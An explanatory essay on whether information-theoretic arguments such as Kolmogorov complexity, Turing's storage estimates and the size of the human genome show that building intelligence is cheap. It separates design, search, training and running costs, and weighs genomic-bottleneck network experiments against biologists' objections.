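# Does information theory show that intelligence is cheap to build?

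## What does it mean to say that an intelligent ability is cheap to build?

Information theory measures messages in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as which way a fair coin fell. A design, such as a blueprint, a computer program or a strand of DNA, can also be a message, so bits can measure how much information it takes to specify a machine or an animal. Some researchers have used this to argue that intelligence, or some part of it, must be easier to build than it looks. A human being's intelligent abilities come from a genome shaped by natural selection and from decades of experience. A language model, an AI system that produces text, gets its abilities from its training data and from scores for its answers. Each of these sources is a channel that can deliver only a limited number of bits. If that number is small, these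 researchers argue, there cannot be much to build.

How far that conclusion follows depends on what "building" means and on who pays for what. Most of the difficulty already appears in an estimate from 1950.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which a machine does well if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. He also guessed, without giving a derivation, how much storage the machine would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end and thought most of that capacity was probably used to store visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if good play took more than 10^9 binary digits, at least against a blind interrogator. That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for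 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic works if they take no days off, since 60,000 digits a day for 18,250 days comes to 1.095 × 10^9 digits. At 250 working days a year, the team would need about 67 years to write 10^9 digits.

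The labour estimate also assumes that a programmer must write all 10^9 digits, but that figure measures what the machine stores while it plays. Turing observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily.

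This "child machine" still needs the 10^9 digits, but most of them come from teaching rather than programming. The total can be divided into design information, the bits that specify a system before it learns anything, and learned content, the bits that the system takes in afterwards. The same division applies to present-day AI. A contributor to the discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that the source code of a machine-learning project commonly holds far less information than the trained model it produces, which can run to terabytes.

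Turing also wrote that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil receives at most about one bit of information from each reward or punishment. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who would end up very sore because every wrong guess brings a blow. He concluded that teaching would also need a channel that could carry more information, and proposed giving the machine orders in a symbolic language. Later writers draw the opposite conclusion from a narrow channel, that little information needed to pass through it.

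### Measuring a description

The description length of an object x is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*).

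The instruction "print 1 a million times" produces a string of a million 1s, and its 23 characters take up 184 bits. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no much shorter description, so a program that prints it has to contain the digits more or less as they stand. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting argument showing that the chance of saving even 20 bits is below one in a million. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, yet a short program computes them. Many of the arguments about intelligence rest on the hope that the brain is more like π than like the coin tosses, and has a short description despite looking hopelessly complicated.

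The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose that a string has a short program in language A and one wants a program for it in language U. It is enough to write an interpreter for A in U, once, and put it in front of the program. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and stays the same whatever x may be. Kolmogorov himself, whom Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* without much ambiguity. By that standard an estimate in the hundreds of millions of bits survives a change of language. A claim that some ability takes fifty bits does not, unless its author has fixed the language beforehand.

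The word "reasonable" matters here because the mathematics allows a language in which a single symbol stands for an entire trained model. Outside computing, there may be no programming language at all. Some other decoder then turns the description into the thing described, as a cell does with DNA, and it is fair to ask how much of the result the decoder supplied.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), accounts for such help. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) gives the trivial case, in which y is x itself and the program only has to copy it. If x is the record of the million coin tosses and y is a copy with one digit wrong, the program must specify the position of the error, which takes about 20 bits. The record is as random as before, but the program needs 20 bits instead of a million because y supplies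 the rest.

In genetics, for example, software can shrink a person's genome by more than 99% by storing only its differences from a reference genome, according to Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?*. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) puts those differences at about 4 megabytes. Asimov Press finds this an odd way to measure the information in DNA, since it leaves out everything that all people share, including whatever makes them people. The complaint is fair, and it applies to every figure that counts only the information added to what was already there.

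Such figures are common in AI because developers usually build abilities on top of a model they have already trained. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Training works by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers in its neural network, of which large models have billions. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further for some task, using worked examples or rewards. If a thousand bits of fine-tuning bring out a new skill, then the skill has low complexity conditional on the pretrained model. That figure doesn't measure how complex the skill would be without the model.

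### The argument in general form

With these definitions the informational arguments have a common shape:

1. A system gained an ability, and everything it gained came through a certain channel.
2. The channel carried at most B bits.
3. So the ability needs at most B bits beyond what was already there.
4. So the ability is cheap to build.

*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* states the first three lines plainly: the information needed to describe a brain cannot exceed the relevant data in the fertilised egg plus any relevant data that arrived after conception. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, pictured a pipeline from DNA through RNA and proteins to the growing brain and finally to human culture. Since later stages can only pass on what earlier ones delivered, Smith took the narrowest stage as the bound.

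The third line has a theorem behind it. For any computable process f, as Finzi and colleagues note,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Let x be the message that came through the channel and f the process that acted on it, such as the growth of an embryo or a training run. However elaborate the result, it needs no longer a description than the message and the process together, because one can always describe it as "what you get by running f on x". The theorem requires a complete description of f. If f includes a cell, a womb and a physical world, we must either count them in that description or treat them as "already there".

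The complexity of an ability is that of the simplest system that has it. Accidents of development help to wire every brain, and a full description of one particular brain would have to record them, but a description of the ability can leave them out if different accidents would have worked as well. Accidents that somebody selected do have to be counted. If someone tries a thousand random starts and keeps the best, the choice adds at most ten bits to the description, which is enough to specify the start that was kept.

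More often, the problem is that the headline tends to omit the phrase "beyond what was already there", which was part of the calculation. Smith located the narrowest stage of the pipeline in the proteins and their interactions, at 2.4 or 32 million bits under two opposite models. Smith then estimated that 2% of this separates humans from "unintelligent" animals, which gave 6 or 81 kilobytes as a bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of human intelligence. But this bound is conditional, because it covers only the information needed to build human intelligence by a builder who already has the animal.

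No theorem lets us infer the fourth line from the third. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not how long the program runs or how anyone found it.

### Four costs

"Cheap" can refer to at least four quantities. The first is the number of bits it takes to write down a design once somebody has it. The second is the work of finding the design, or search cost, which may include years of research and failed prototypes or, in the case of evolution, the deaths of a very large number of organisms. The third is the arithmetic and data needed for training, usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The fourth is the additional arithmetic needed every time the system does anything.

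Turing had a view on all four. He thought a description of the child machine would be short. He did not expect anyone to find a good one at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, but hoped it would be faster because an experimenter who can trace a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough to run it, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Any of these four judgments could be wrong even if the others were right.

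The computation needed to train and run current language models follows simple rules of thumb. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the approximation that Finzi and colleagues use, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text thus needs 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train and 2 billion for each token it later reads. If the developer wants to train on a thousand times as much text, changing one number in the training code is enough, which adds about ten bits to the code's length. Training then takes a thousand times as many operations, not counting the work of finding the text, while running the model takes the same number of operations per token as before.

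Chess shows that a program can be easy to design and still take far too long to run. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine that plays perfectly. It considers every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards to find the best first move. The design fits on a page or two, needs no training, and took no great search to find. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120. Shannon wrote that at one variation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though his own assumptions give about 3 × 10^106. Hsu (2025), *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that hardware has since become something like 10^8 times faster, which reduces the time to about 10^98 years. Even a program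 that examined each possible position only once would need more than 10^21 years on the same hardware.

Shannon also considered the opposite design, a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every position. Looking up a move would be instant, but the dictionary would have about 10^43 entries, too many for anyone to store. The search program, in practice, could never finish choosing its first move. Yet the two machines have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, because the short search program could print the entire dictionary given unlimited time, which means the dictionary also has a short description.

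AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the trained network is large and plays better than any human. By the classical measures, the network contains almost no information beyond those rules and that algorithm. They regard this as a fault in the measures, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The objection seems right when the question is how much computation an ability takes to build, because the classical measures leave out the information in AlphaZero's network that took computation to produce.

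The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a variant of the measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This variant has important uses, but it is a misleading guide to how much computation a program needs, because even an enormous running time has a small logarithm. Searching Shannon's 10^120 variations would add only about 400 bits, as much as fifty typed characters.

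Very small programs can run even longer. Readers of *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* discuss "busy beaver" machines, simple computers that run for as long as possible for their size and then stop. One with five internal states, whose rule table fits into 46 bits, runs for 47,176,870 steps. A sixth state adds about 12 bits, and the longest-running six-state machine listed in the discussion takes a number of steps too large for anyone to write out in decimal.

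A design can also be short and quick to run but still hard to find. Turing put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to an untried number. Brain scientists are in a similar position, since they can observe a great deal of behaviour but don't have the program's code. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks, Michael Nielsen argues from the genome that people can probably come to understand the principles of the brain's architecture. But he doubts that a program of a thousand lines will ever be enough for intelligence, and he approvingly quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the advances needed may lie "one hundred Nobel prizes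 away".

The more careful advocates of cheap intelligence at least sometimes argue separately for a simple design, low training compute and little research effort. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, holds that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", partly because the design of the brain has to fit into a small genome. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, but he bases that guess on views about what the brain computes, not on the size of the genome. He is cautious about how hard the core is to find. He writes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it, and he compares it to proofs that look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. His boldest estimate is that, once an approach based on this core does anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of further research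 will take it to superintelligence. His main reason is the simplicity of the core, so this estimate relies mainly on the inference that something with a short description takes little effort to develop.

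## How much information does the genome carry for building a brain?

DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, C, G and T. Each position in the chain holds one of the four, so it can carry at most two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, called base pairs because each unit has a fixed partner on the opposite strand, so it can carry at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A fertilised egg has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds only a few megabytes.

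The genome bound is the claim that the brain's design information cannot exceed this figure. It counts only DNA and assumes a living cell to read it. Though rough, the bound rules out one way of specifying a brain, and some writers believe it also shows how little code a machine intelligence would need.

### Rules instead of a wiring list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how much space a full list of the brain's connections would take. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 10^3 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. That makes 10^14 connections. Picking out the target of one connection from 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits, so the list needs

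10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The list gives only the existence of each connection, and recording its strength would take a few bits more. An efficient list could save about a quarter of the total, since the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter, but no saving of that size closes the gap. The cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 10^10 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put its wiring at 10^15 bits or more.

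The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for a full table of the worm's wiring. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would take 302², or 91,204, bits. The worm's genome of 10^8 base pairs can hold 2 × 10^8 bits, about 2,000 times as many. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, but neither fact proves that their DNA stores the wiring as a table. The human genome is about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

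The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring, and rules can be very short. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues mention rules closer to biology, in which growing nerve fibres find their targets by the molecules on the surface of other cells, or development repeats one module many times across the cortex. Zador gives a different kind of rule, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Like Shannon's perfect chess program, this rule is short but takes an enormous amount of computation to carry out. The brain's wiring rules could also be short but laborious to follow.

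### From the whole genome to the brain's share

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, has used the bound to estimate how much code a simulated brain would need. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* reports that he starts with about 800 million bytes and reduces them to about 50 million through lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding information. He assigns half of that to the brain, giving 25 million bytes, or "a million lines of code". His figures have varied. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he put the useful information in the entire genome at 23 million bytes and remarked that Microsoft Word is larger, while in Terasem Journals he gave 50 to 100 million.

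John Carmack, a video-game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, reasons similarly in Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence*. He says that a person's DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and that the part for the brain is tiny, "like 40 megabytes", and not tightly coded. He expects that one person could write the program for a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can, in "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". But at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line, 40 megabytes would make 1.6 million lines. For his estimate to hold, nearly all of the 40 megabytes must be redundant or unrelated to intelligence. He gives better support for it when he notes that the core code of systems such as the language model GPT-3 runs to thousands of lines, though that code leaves out everything the model learned.

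Compression is the easiest step in these estimates to check. Kurzweil's main example of redundancy is Alu, a short sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Smith counts over a million copies, but they make up only about 11% of our DNA, so deleting every one would still leave 89%. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) compressed the complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, the best result on the standard benchmark at the time and more than ten times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes. *Data compression for sequencing data* also describes a single genome, stored at two bits per base, as almost incompressible. Removing repeats saves so little space because old copies have each picked up their own random mutations, and a lossless compressor has to record them all. A better program might compress the genome somewhat further, but random mutations have no short description.

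Estimates of tens of megabytes count only part of the genome. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of the rest seems to do little or nothing. Biologists estimate how much of it is useful by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but natural selection tends to remove the harmful ones, so a stretch of DNA that has changed unusually little over millions of years probably has a function. Geneticists call such DNA constrained.

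Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated that 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million base pairs, is constrained (*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*). A later comparison of 240 mammals raised the estimate to at least 11.6% (Ponting, 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*). That is 332 million base pairs, or 83 megabytes, though the researchers could pinpoint only 101 million of them individually. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* compares only primates and reports constrained elements covering 5.1% of the human genome. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead used genetic differences among living people, and concluded that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins (*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*).

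Estimates from these methods differ by a factor of about two, and each method has known errors. Comparing distant species underestimates the information because it misses DNA that became useful recently, and Rands and colleagues found that useful noncoding DNA is gained and lost quickly as species evolve. Allowing two bits for every constrained base overestimates it, because many positions tolerate some changes. Even in the most conserved 5% of the noncoding regions they examined, Di and colleagues inferred that 45% of mutations make no real difference.

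Some biologists think the useful share is far larger. Cells copy at least 75% of the genome into RNA, and *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* describes the argument over whether this copying is mostly noise as unresolved. *Genomic indicators of gene function* sets out the sceptics' case that biochemical activity does not establish function without evidence of an effect on survival or reproduction. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* reports that in worms, selection removes most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements, even between genes, so DNA that tolerates single-letter changes may still matter. Counting such DNA as functional would increase the size of the functional genome more than the information in it. If a stretch of 4,000 base pairs only has to be the right length, describing it takes about 12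 bits, rather than the 8,000 needed to specify its exact sequence.

Nobody has measured the brain's share of the functional DNA. Kurzweil guesses half, and Carmack's 40 megabytes is about 5% of the whole genome. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* puts the relevant DNA at 75 to 115 megabytes and leaves the brain's part open. The share is also hard to define, since many of the genes that build a brain also build other organs. But an upper bound doesn't require knowing the share, because the brain's part cannot be larger than the whole. If the estimates of constraint are about right, that limits it to roughly 80 megabytes, the figure for all functional DNA.

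Smith's bottleneck calculation gives much lower numbers because it describes a cell's chemistry instead of its DNA. Smith treats the cell as a network of chemicals and counts the bits needed to write down the equations for how their concentrations affect one another. The smaller of Smith's two models has 23,000 proteins, one per gene, and 10,000 other chemicals. Each chemical responds to two others, and choosing that pair takes about 29 bits. Another 48 bits set the strengths of its interactions, and 5 set its starting concentration. At 82 bits each, 33,000 chemicals need 2.7 million bits. (Smith's published total is 2.4 million, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. The same correction raises the larger model from 32 to 37 million.) The number of genes comes from data, but the two interactions per chemical and the precision of each number are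 assumptions. Smith allows for a factor-of-three error in either direction.

The equations also assume that molecules with the right behaviour are available. Smith gives a second estimate, adapted from Baum, that shows how much this assumption shortens the description. An average protein is a chain of 300 amino acids of 20 kinds, and spelling it out takes about 1,297 bits. In one experiment, about one random short protein in 10^11 could bind ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. If other functions are equally rare, a protein can be specified by what it does in log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits, 35 times fewer. Doubling this to allow for gene regulation gives 1.7 million bits for a human being. But the description is shorter because it leaves the search to the builder, who knows only what the protein should do and would have to test about 10^11 random candidates to find one that works.

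| Quantity | Megabytes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, two bits per base pair | 750 | Measured |
| Whole genome after lossless compression (Sousa and colleagues) | 539 | Measured |
| DNA constrained across mammals (Ponting) | 83 | Estimated from 240 species |
| DNA constrained across primates | 39 | Estimated from 239 species |
| Brain's share, Carmack | 40 | Guess |
| Brain's share, Kurzweil | 25 | Guessed half of a compressed size that tests contradict |
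| Cell chemistry, corrected (Smith) | 0.3 or 4.6 | Gene count from data, interactions assumed |

### A small network that generates a large one

Counting bits cannot show that rules short enough to fit in a genome can produce a useful network. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. They used a small network to generate a larger one, then measured how well the larger network performed before it had any training of its own.

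Each unit in the large network has a label, a string of binary digits loosely modelled on the molecular tags that neurons carry. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs a single number, the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connection produces the large network. The small network represents the genome, and generating the connections represents the growth of the brain.

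The researchers started the large network with random connections, trained it briefly on its task, and then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The large network began the next round from the small network's imperfect copy. Over many rounds, this process favoured solutions that performed well and that the small network could reproduce.

Their first task was MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters. With random connection strengths it got 10% of the digits right, which is chance, and ordinary training raised that to about 98% after about 20 passes through the training images. A set of small networks with 1,973 parameters in total, 322 times fewer, generated a large network that scored 94% on new images with no further training. With only 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer than the large network, the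 score was 79%. When the researchers randomly rearranged the generated connection strengths, accuracy fell back to chance, which shows that the small networks had captured where each strength belonged and not just which strengths were common.

CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of things such as airplanes, cats and cars, is harder. The large network for this task had nine layers and about 1.4 million connection strengths. After 92-fold compression it started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% when fully trained. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well as a trained one from its first game, and performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold. For a simulated running cheetah, the researchers highlight a compression of only 4.9-fold, and performance declined modestly beyond that. Cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally, whereas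 ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled along or slid on their backs. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

The researchers had thought that compression might help a network learn by keeping its most general features, but some results went against this. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks began with a higher score but then learned no faster than networks that started at random. Compression also didn't help with Fashion-MNIST, a related task that uses pictures of clothing in the same format as the digit images. A network generated from the digit images learned it slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

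Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. The compressed network matched an uncompressed transfer while passing on 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to hold features useful for many kinds of images, while the last layers seem to hold information about particular categories.

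These compression ratios measure how much shorter a network's description becomes, and a shorter description can take more training to find. For the MNIST digit reader, the researchers ran 500 rounds and trained the large network on 10,000 images, a sixth of an epoch, in each. That adds up to about 83 epochs, roughly four times what ordinary training took, before counting the training of the small networks.

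These ratios are also far below the roughly 600,000 to 1 ratio between a list of the brain's connections and the human genome. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method can scale, because the length of the labels needed to tell N neurons apart grows only as log N, and the smallest possible generating network grows with label length. So a tiny network could address every connection in a huge brain. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a small network could also give those connections useful strengths, and the cheetah result suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task.

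Later work has found cases where the ratio improves as the problem grows. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a memory network out of identical modules and used a small network to generate the connections between them. The tasks required it to track up to 40 recent digits. The number of trained parameters rose in proportion to memory length and to the square of module size with direct training, but hardly rose with memory length when the small network generated the connections. Systems with small modules also withstood random disturbances better with the generating network. Repetition helps here because one rule can wire many copies of the same part.

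Both groups trained their networks by calculating how each parameter should change, which evolution cannot do. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* describes an experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that comes closer to biology. They used an evolution-like search to adjust only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning.

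### Innate abilities or a way of learning?

The bound limits how much information the genome carries about the brain but doesn't show what that information is for. In Zador's view, most of it specifies innate abilities in compressed form. Many animals can do things they have had too little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind. Zador also argues that evolution favors innate abilities. If two species end up equally capable, but one is born with 98% of its adult performance and the other with 50%, the first will outbreed the second because more of its young survive and they can reproduce sooner.

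On this account, much of what looks like learning took place during evolution, which drew on the lives of a vast number of animals and passed on a summary through the genome. Zador suggests that the summary's small size may be useful because it favours general wiring rules over details that happened to suit a particular time and place. The genome could apparently have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. He accepts that animals also learn. An animal may be born with a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

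The rival view is that the genome mainly supplies a general way of learning, and experience fills in the rest. Kurzweil writes in Edge that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. Carmack describes the brain as a simple program running at massive scale. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, similarly hold that the genome specifies a developmental process that produces a brain able to learn from its surroundings.

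Some of Zador's evidence fits this reading. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, which suggests that one basic circuit can learn very different tasks. He also calls humans an outlier, because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Spiders and colts are good evidence that a genome can encode skills, but weaker evidence about mathematics or chess, which no one is born knowing.

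Eighty megabytes has room for both a learning rule and a large stock of instincts, so we can't infer from the genome's size which of them intelligence depends on more. If it depends mostly on one compact learning rule, a programmer who found the rule could write it down and let the machine learn the rest from experience. If it depends on thousands of separate innate adjustments, the programmer would have to rediscover or replace them one by one, even though their full description might be no longer than the rule's. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their networks' starting connections but left the learning rule unchanged, so their experiments bear mainly on innate skill. They suggest optimising the connections and the rule together as a next step.

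## Does a small genome show that the brain's design is simple?

If only about 80 megabytes of our DNA is functional, the rules for growing a brain must be short. Some critics object that the genome is only part of the description, because DNA builds nothing without a cell to read it. Others hold that a brain gains information as it grows. Even if the figure is right, it may not show that the design is simple, because 80 megabytes is enough to describe a very complicated machine.

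### What the cell contributes

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The biologist P. Z. Myers replied fiercely to press reports of Kurzweil's "million lines of code". "The genome is not the program; it's the data", Myers wrote in a piece that Gizmodo reprinted. He saw the program as the organism's development, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. He reckoned that Kurzweil would reduce it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists had to discover by experiment how RHEB affects other proteins, because nobody could calculate those effects from the sequence.

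The 12-byte figure is a little unfair, because RHEB's sequence takes 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes, and Kurzweil expected to save space mainly on repeated DNA. Myers was right that nobody could work out the protein's function from its sequence, but that difficulty is a matter of computation and research. A short program can be very hard to predict, as Turing's program on the Manchester computer was. The genome bound fails only if something other than DNA supplies much of the brain's design.

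Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He claimed only that the genome limits the information in a brain before the brain interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the information in a seed is not an upper bound on a process that keeps adding more. He pointed out that the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not limit the software that people write for it, and that a perfect emulator of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

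But games reach a computer from outside, so their counterpart in a brain is learned content, which the genome bound excludes by definition. In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurologist went further, arguing that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. So even the basic layout of a working brain depends partly on input from outside. Still, an engineer can use a camera and a microphone to get light and speech from the same world as a child does, without writing them into the design.

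The cell's contribution is harder to dismiss. To run a program written in DNA, a computer would need an interpreter that simulates the relevant chemistry, the egg and the womb. Mathematically, this interpreter could be far longer than the genome.

The interpreter probably contains little brain design. Genes encode the enzymes that copy DNA and most of the machinery that builds proteins, and the genome's size already includes those genes. An egg also contains proteins encoded by the mother's genes, but her genome is of the same kind and size. This machinery is also much older than brains. Yeasts, plants and sponges have no brains, yet they turn genes into proteins in essentially the same way as animals that do. Machinery that evolved in organisms without brains could contain the plan of a brain only by an extraordinary coincidence.

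Werner (2011), in *On Programs and Genomes*, gives a further reason by comparing species. If two genomes in identical eggs and identical wombs grew into two different animals, only the genomes could account for the difference. The physics of how cells push and stick together is also much the same in all mammals, so it can't explain why a human differs from a rhino. This is good evidence about what makes species differ, but it can't reveal information outside the genome that all mammals share. The comparison with yeasts and sponges does more to rule out such information.

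In one online exchange, a critic suggested that the missing information might lie in the laws of physics. The first 30 billion decimal digits of a single physical constant would hold about 100 billion bits, roughly 16 times the genome's capacity, and tiny changes can have large effects in a chaotic system. A defender of the bound replied that the constants have stayed the same since the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, while genomes changed and very different brains evolved in dolphins, parrots and octopuses. An embryo also has to develop properly despite the random motion of its molecules, which would overwhelm any instruction in the billionth digit of a constant.

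Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds something similar from them. After training on pictures of horses, the network can produce pictures of new horses. In the analogy, the embryo's cells are the decoder, the half of the network that does the rebuilding. In an artificial autoencoder, most of the information about what horses look like is in the decoder's parameters, and the few numbers in the middle only select one horse. If embryos worked like that, the cell would matter more, and we could infer very little from the genome's size. But Mitchell and Cheney also point out that an embryo has to build its own decoders as it grows. It does so largely from instructions in the genome, so the genome's size already includes most of the decoders'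 information.

Defenders of the bound have also compared the genome to a slip of paper, found on a spy, with only "85" written on it. The officer who finds it can't tell what the number means, but can tell that it gives the recipient very little new information. The basic machinery of a cell contains no plan for a brain, so the message in the DNA has to supply one, and we know its length.

The bound on design information therefore still holds, but Kurzweil's conversion of bytes into lines of code may not. Cells divide, move and stick to one another by themselves, so a few bytes of DNA can put these abilities to use. A programmer can rely on other built-in abilities, such as exact arithmetic and perfect copying. Some rules may therefore be shorter in DNA than in code, and others longer. Nobody knows whether a brain's design would be longer or shorter in code overall.

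### Does growth add information?

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Freie Universität Berlin, studies how genes wire the brains of fruit flies. His book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (Princeton University Press) argues that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a step-by-step process that takes time and energy. At each step, genes make products that change which genes can become active next, he explains in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021). He objects to AI researchers who argue that a gigabyte of DNA is far too little to matter, so everything must come from learning. He replies that a gigabyte can produce a great deal more through growth, and the evidence about wiring rules supports him on this point.

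In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), Hiesinger gives the example of an apple seed. Someone who had never seen an apple tree could read all the DNA in the seed and still not know what would grow from it. His mathematical model for this is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. The new colour of each cell depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so eight bits specify a complete rule. One of these, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row, so there is no general formula for predicting what it will do. Hiesinger says you have to let the pattern grow to find out what row 1,000 looks like. He accepts that Rule 110 is far too simple to be a good model of brain development, but he takes it to show that time and energy add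 information.

By the classical measures, simple rules don't produce complex output, even when the output looks intricate. For example, "Row 1,000 of Rule 110, starting from a single black cell" completely describes that row. The description takes eight bits for the rule, about ten for the row number, and a short program to run the rule, so the row's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "complexity". *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) holds that self-organisation has to close the gap between the small genome and the long list of the brain's connections. It likens the brain to a Julia set, an infinitely detailed shape generated by a very short formula. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* starts from a similar gap but argues that a full wiring diagram of the brain must be hugely redundant, which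 sounds like the opposite conclusion. The two views are compatible because the first is about the length of the list, while the second is about the length of the rules that generate it.

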